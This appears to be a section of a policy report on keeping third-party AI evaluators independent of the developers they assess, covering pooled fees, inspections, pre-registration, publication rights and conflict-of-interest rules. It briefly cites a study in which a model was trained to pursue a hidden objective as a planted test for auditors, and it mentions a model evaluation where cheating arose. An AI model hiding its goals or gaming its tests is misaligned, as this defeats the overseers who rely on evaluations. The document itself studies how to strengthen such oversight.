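Disclosure helps readers judge a report, but it does not reduce the commissioner's powers. Several proposed reforms would remove some of them. Many of the people proposing these reforms work for organisations that evaluate AI and would gain work or money from the change. Their proposals still deserve consideration, but these interests are a reason to look for evidence from people with less at stake. Most of that evidence comes from outside AI.

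### Assigning evaluators and pooling fees

The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence for not letting commissioners choose their evaluators, although it also changed the evaluators' pay and added back-checks. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of evaluators statewide in 2015.

A similar reform of American credit ratings failed. In May 2010, the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for Senator Al Franken's proposal to have a board assign agencies to rate complex securities. The final law replaced the proposal with a study, and no assignment system followed.

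In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that leading AI developers pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the evaluators. Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025 that would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, which Koivula and Tlaie compare with the audit fees of large American companies. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, but the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, would convene the founding members and provide the initial funding.

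Contributions to this fund would grow with AI spending, but a developer could presumably stop paying after a report it disliked. Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate evaluators after a set period. Gujarat's old system had a three-year limit and false reports were still common, so rotation probably adds little unless someone other than the developer picks the replacement.

Kalkar and colleagues propose making payment compulsory by law. They point to Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, so it cannot take that money back, but the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust.

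Under one proposal, one body would decide which evaluators are qualified, and a separately governed fund administrator would collect the fees and award the work. Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan, and the administrator would compare prices only among bids that met the technical requirements. A developer could object to an evaluator by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of expertise, but could not pick a replacement. The fund would pay evaluators as they completed agreed stages of work, with no bonus for a favourable report or for finding more faults. It would also keep a reserve for repeat evaluations, which neither the developers nor the original evaluator could block.

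An evaluator under this plan would still want future work, so it might try to please the administrator instead of the developer. This is probably an improvement, since the administrator has less reason to want a favorable report. But a government that wanted its AI companies to grow quickly could appoint an administrator who shared that aim.

The Health Effects Institute, which the American government and the motor industry fund jointly, is an encouraging precedent. In the 1990s, industry groups challenged a Harvard study that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. The institute commissioned a reanalysis of the data, published in 2000, that largely confirmed the link. Industry money did not prevent a result that was unwelcome to the industry, although this is a single case and the government paid a large share.

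A less encouraging example is the fee that drug companies pay to the FDA, which Kalkar and colleagues also cite as a model. Those fees came with the review deadlines discussed earlier. Companies required by law to fund a system are likely to ask for something in return, and a faster timetable is an obvious request.

All four people who wrote the proposal are affiliated with Humane Intelligence or Civitaas Insights, which work on AI evaluation. The fund they propose would give grants for shared methods and new entrants, and two of them organise a project that develops such methods. But the proposal would bar evaluators from governing the fund and from selling advice to the companies they evaluate.

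### Inspecting the evaluators

After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects a selection of the audits done by each firm it oversees. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, studied foreign companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB could inspect many of their auditors, but some governments, including China's, kept its inspectors out.

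Auditors that the PCAOB could inspect warned more often that a client might not survive, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, than auditors it could not inspect. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Lamoreaux found no such differences before inspections began, which makes it less likely that the auditors open to inspection had always been better. However, countries that refuse inspectors may have come to differ in other ways over the same years, and all three outcomes are indirect measures of audit quality.

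Inspection works on the chance of exposure in the condition for shading. In the invented example from earlier, where exposure cost the evaluator 40 fees, shading stopped being profitable once the chance of exposure passed 7.5%. If inspectors re-examine one evaluation in five and detect shading half the time, the chance is

0.2 × 0.5 = 10%

That is enough to deter shading. But if the client also buys consulting from the evaluator, an adverse report costs the evaluator 12 fees, and the chance of exposure would have to exceed 30% to deter shading. The same inspections would then fail, which supports combining them with a ban on other business between evaluator and client. The law that created the PCAOB also banned auditors from selling certain other services to their audit clients.

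Inspectors also have to keep their plans secret. Between 2015 and 2017, the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of upcoming PCAOB inspections from PCAOB staff it had hired or was in touch with. KPMG partners used the lists to review and improve the paperwork for the audits due to be inspected. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Inspection is also expensive. The PCAOB's 2025 budget, which also covered other work, was about $400 million.

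*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an evaluator's accreditation. Kalkar and colleagues propose that inspectors examine a mix of randomly chosen evaluations, high-stakes ones, and any that drew credible complaints. If inspectors found a conclusion unsupported, the evaluator would have to redo the work at its own expense. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, recommends that professional associations investigate complaints and expel members where appropriate.

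Much of an AI evaluator's work is harder to check than a pollution reading. A second team can repeat a set of automated tests if the developer has kept the same checkpoint, but if the first team made a judgement, the second may only be able to disagree with it. One way to check evaluators' judgement is to give them a problem whose answer the examiner knows. Forensic laboratories already use such tests, and Kalkar and colleagues suggest slipping them into evaluators' routine work where that is feasible.

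Anthropic has shown that evaluators can be tested with a planted hazard, for at least one kind of hazard. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which had no access to the training data or the model's internal workings, failed. A single artificial model is little evidence of how often evaluators would find a naturally occurring fault, but repeated trials of this kind could provide an error rate for evaluators' judgement, which the field lacks.

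### Recording the plan before the test

Since about 2000, researchers have increasingly had to register clinical trials in a public database and name their main outcome in advance. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of ways to prevent or treat heart disease, all funded by an American public institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 later trials (8%).

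This comparison cannot show that registration caused the fall, because registration began for all the trials at about the same time. Ordinary treatment for heart disease had also improved, making it harder for a new treatment to do better, and researchers may already have found the easiest gains. But about half of the later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related outcome other than the main one. Without a registered plan, researchers could have presented that outcome as the main result in some of these trials, so registration is a plausible explanation for part of the fall.

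Registration achieves less if nobody compares the plan with the report. For *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered plans or protocols. They judged that 58 had discrepancies requiring a correction letter. The journals published 23 of the letters.

In AI evaluations, a registered plan would limit the commissioner's power to choose the outcome after seeing the results. It could name the hazards, model version, number of attempts, scoring rule and danger threshold. A plan for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, would have settled in advance whether cheating counted as failure. A public register would also show that an evaluation had taken place, so readers would notice if its report never appeared.

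*PREP-Eval v1.0* is a step-by-step protocol for planning, registering and reporting AI evaluations, in which evaluators document and justify any departure from the plan. Kalkar and colleagues propose basing the evaluator's contract on such a plan. They add that "insufficient evidence" should be an acceptable finding, so that a developer cannot pass by withholding data.

If the evaluator published its plan too early, the developer would know what to prepare for. The evaluator could instead give the plan to a third party and publish it with the results. Some tests have to stay private for longer. SecureBio shares some of its tasks with no one outside the organisation and compares models' scores on these with their scores on the rest. A large difference might mean that the other tasks had leaked.

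Registration suits standard tests better than open-ended search, because evaluators can't list unexpected behaviour in advance. A strict rule could push them back toward checklists. Kalkar and colleagues sensibly let evaluators explore, as long as the report separates those findings from the planned tests.

### Fixed rights to publish

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter of September 2026 asks developers to let evaluators publish both findings and evidence. Developers could redact material only within a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. The letter also asks for direct communication with a company's board and for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. SecureBio already tells developers that they may not redact its results to hide poor performance.

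These rules do not specify who decides whether a passage contains a trade secret. Kalkar and colleagues would send disputes over access to an arbitration authority with binding powers, and a similar body could rule on redactions. But their plan gives the public less than the letter does. The full report would go to the developer, the oversight body and, where necessary, regulators and courts. Companies that use the model would get the findings relevant to them, and the public would get a structured statement of each evaluation's coverage, result and limits. That statement would give readers some of what they need to judge a clean report, but not the evidence behind its conclusion.

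A right or duty to publish also needs enforcement. American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post results within a year of completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due to report. About 41% had met the deadline, and 64% had reported at some point. The authorities had not fined anyone for missing the deadline.

The strongest argument against firm publication rights is that most AI evaluations are voluntary, so a developer that cannot control what an evaluator publishes may invite fewer evaluators or give them less access. Anthropic accepted such terms with METR in October 2026, which is some evidence against this concern, but it did so under heavy public pressure. A law requiring outside evaluation would largely remove the problem, because developers could no longer refuse to invite anyone.

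### Public evaluators

A government body such as AISI does not need a developer's fees, and it can test for hazards that no developer would pay anyone to find. AISI's result on supply-chain attacks by Astra showed how useful a separate source can be. But unless the law compels developers to cooperate, a public evaluator depends on them for early access, much as METR does.

Public evaluators can also share a company's concerns about money. In 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone a safety inspection of its reactor. When workers inspected the reactor in early 2002, they found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in its lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the cooling water. The commission's inspector general concluded that a desire to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the delay.

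Political control is a further risk. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, removed its chair in 2021 and pushed out another in 2025. That year the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the final law left this out. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a body outside government might be better protected from political shifts and could pay more than the government does.

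Brundage and colleagues also prefer private auditors to complete reliance on the state, which they doubt has enough expertise or speed. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that he co-founded the nonprofit institute to make such audits "effective and universal", so he starts with a strong commitment to private auditing. A mixed system might be safer than either, because a public laboratory and a private evaluator face different pressures and are less likely to hide the same fault.

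### The evaluators' own rules

Most current protection comes from rules that evaluators wrote for themselves. The main one is AEF-1, a standard developed by SecureBio and other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. It forbids the AI developer from controlling the evaluator's organisation or finances. According to SecureBio, it also requires that funding not depend on the results and that the evaluator keep control of its methods and analysis. An evaluator must also disclose conflicts of interest and say whether redactions affect its conclusions.

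Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that these rules have large gaps:

- AEF-1 asks whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. It does not ask about a job they have just left or one they are discussing. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about the previous 48 months.
- The ban on control covers the developer being evaluated but not its competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI's models. If Anthropic still holds its shares, Goodfire would have to disclose them under AEF-1 but could still do the work.
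- The standard does not deal with the hope of future access.

According to Bak-Coleman, one of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during the assessment published in November 2026, but METR could still correctly answer "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. He cites METR's disclosures, so METR apparently told readers something the checklist did not require. The case is a good reason to change the checklist, but it does not show that the prospect of a job affected the findings.

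The recommendations in *Frontier AI Auditing* would close some of these gaps. Brundage and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of financial relationships and a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. They also want standardised contracts, so that companies could not shop for a lenient auditor, and an urgent search for other ways to pay for audits. Several people listed on the paper work for organisations that might do such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, but many of the recommendations would restrict those organisations.

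Strict rules would also exclude many of the few people who can do this work. If three rules, on past jobs, shares and family ties, each excluded a third of the experts, and the conflicts were unrelated, only about 30% would remain. The real loss would be smaller because the same people often have several conflicts. Someone who has just left a developer, for example, is also likely to own its shares.

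A less drastic option is to restrict what a conflicted expert may decide. Bak-Coleman describes a rule that two American heart associations use when writing treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a company that makes a competing product may join the discussion but may not vote on the relevant recommendations. Similarly, a former OpenAI engineer could help an evaluator understand OpenAI's systems without deciding whether they were safe.

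Evaluators that refuse developers' money can still have other financial interests. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that many of the Forum's 12 member organisations depend on a connected group of charities and wealthy donors, some of whom have ties to AI companies. A donor with shares in a developer might prefer reassuring findings, and one who has long warned of catastrophe might prefer alarming ones. He documents connections but does not show that any donor changed a report, so calling the evaluations "captured" goes further than his evidence. Evaluators could answer much of the objection by publishing their large donors' stakes in AI companies.

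Shared beliefs may be harder to address than financial conflicts. Kalkar and colleagues cite concerns that evaluators and developers' staff often belong to the same social circles and hold similar views about which AI risks matter. An honest evaluator who shares the developer's views could overlook the same hazards. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks developers to use several evaluators with different viewpoints and to let them publish disagreements. The signatories include the heads of several evaluation organisations, which would get more work if developers agreed.

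### Designing an embedded assessment

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a developer and an evaluator have to settle. The table contrasts the option that leaves the developer most control with the one the paper recommends.

| Question | Most control for the developer | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | A single narrow subject | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on those agents, and model alignment |
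| How do they gather information? | Documents the developer selects | Systems, staff and documents, on the same terms as comparable employees |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period | Continuously |
| When do they come? | When the developer chooses | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Terms that the developer can revise as it goes | Access, security, independence and legal protection agreed in advance |
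| What do they publish? | Nothing | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular | A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body, and eventually government |

OpenAI's November agreements fall well short of this because they are fixed pilots on narrow subjects. Charnock and colleagues accept periodic reviews as a temporary step but do not consider them equivalent. They also want the developer to publish which recommendations it will adopt and its progress on them. This matters because an evaluator's power over publication achieves little if the developer can ignore the findings.

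Apollo Research likewise warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings barely influence decisions. It has a clear interest in such evaluations, since it had a contract for this work within two months.

Continuous presence can weaken independence because people who share an office for months tend to adopt each other's assumptions. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which stations examiners inside large banks, asked the finance professor David Beim to investigate its failings after the 2008 crisis. His 2009 report described a culture in which examiners deferred to the banks and avoided raising objections. One employee told him they saw this happening within three weeks of starting the job. Beim relied on interviews with a limited number of staff, so his report shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

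An evaluator could reduce this risk by rotating the people on site and having colleagues elsewhere write the conclusions. However, a newcomer needs weeks to learn a developer's systems, and colleagues who never visit may miss context that would change their judgement. A reasonable compromise would be to stagger the rotation so that every team had both experienced and new members.

### What current laws and agreements require

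The table compares measures that require or promise an evaluation with California's laws, which regulate the people who offer one. The American entries follow Kalkar and colleagues' account of the laws as of October 2026. Details of the Illinois law come from Charnock and colleagues, and those of the White House accord come from NPR. "Not stated" means these accounts give no rule.

| Measure | Status | Who selects | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who may publish |
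|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | Voluntary to sign | The developer | Not specified | The Code sets requirements and the developer applies them | No general right for evaluators; their reports go to the EU's AI Office where confidentiality allows |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; yearly audits from 2028 | The developer | Apparently the developer, but the auditor must be "financially independent" | The law: compliance with its own requirements | Not stated |
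| California SB 813 | Enacted; a state agency approves evaluators | The developer, if it wants an evaluation | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted; auditors must register by 2029 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Proposed in Congress | Not stated, but from licensed evaluators | Not stated | The law: whether large developers are reducing catastrophic risks, every six months | Not stated |
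| White House accord | Voluntary | The company | Not stated | The company's safety practices | Not stated |

These measures are mostly meant to ensure that the evaluator is competent. That would help against the worst auditors in Gujarat, but not against a competent evaluator that wants to keep its client. None of the measures clearly takes the choice of evaluator away from the developer, and none creates a pooled fund.

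The EU Code has the most detailed rules, but it allows two exceptions. A developer need not use an outside evaluator if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process. It is also excused if it searches early and cannot find a qualified evaluator, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. Both exceptions are reasonable in a field with so few experts, but they mean that the developer makes the first judgement about whether it needs an evaluator.

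Under the Illinois law, auditors check whether developers comply with requirements that include publishing a safety framework, which the developer writes. An auditor may therefore spend much of its time checking whether the company followed its own plan, as the auditor at Jensen Farms checked whether the shed met a checklist. The requirement that auditors be financially independent could be powerful if it barred developers from paying them, but someone else would then have to pay.

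Kalkar and colleagues report that Connecticut is starting a pilot scheme with up to five approved evaluators, and that companies that pass an evaluation can use the result to support their defence in civil cases. This gives developers a reason to volunteer, but it also makes a lenient report more valuable.

A draft federal bill of June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Some protection seems necessary, because a small nonprofit could not survive a long case against a large developer. But this protection would also reduce what an evaluator loses if it is caught shading. If lawsuits made up half of the 40-fee loss in the invented example, removing them would make shading profitable until the chance of exposure reached 15%, twice the earlier figure. Lawmakers could instead protect evaluators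 only from suits by the developers they evaluate, and let people harmed by a negligent report sue.
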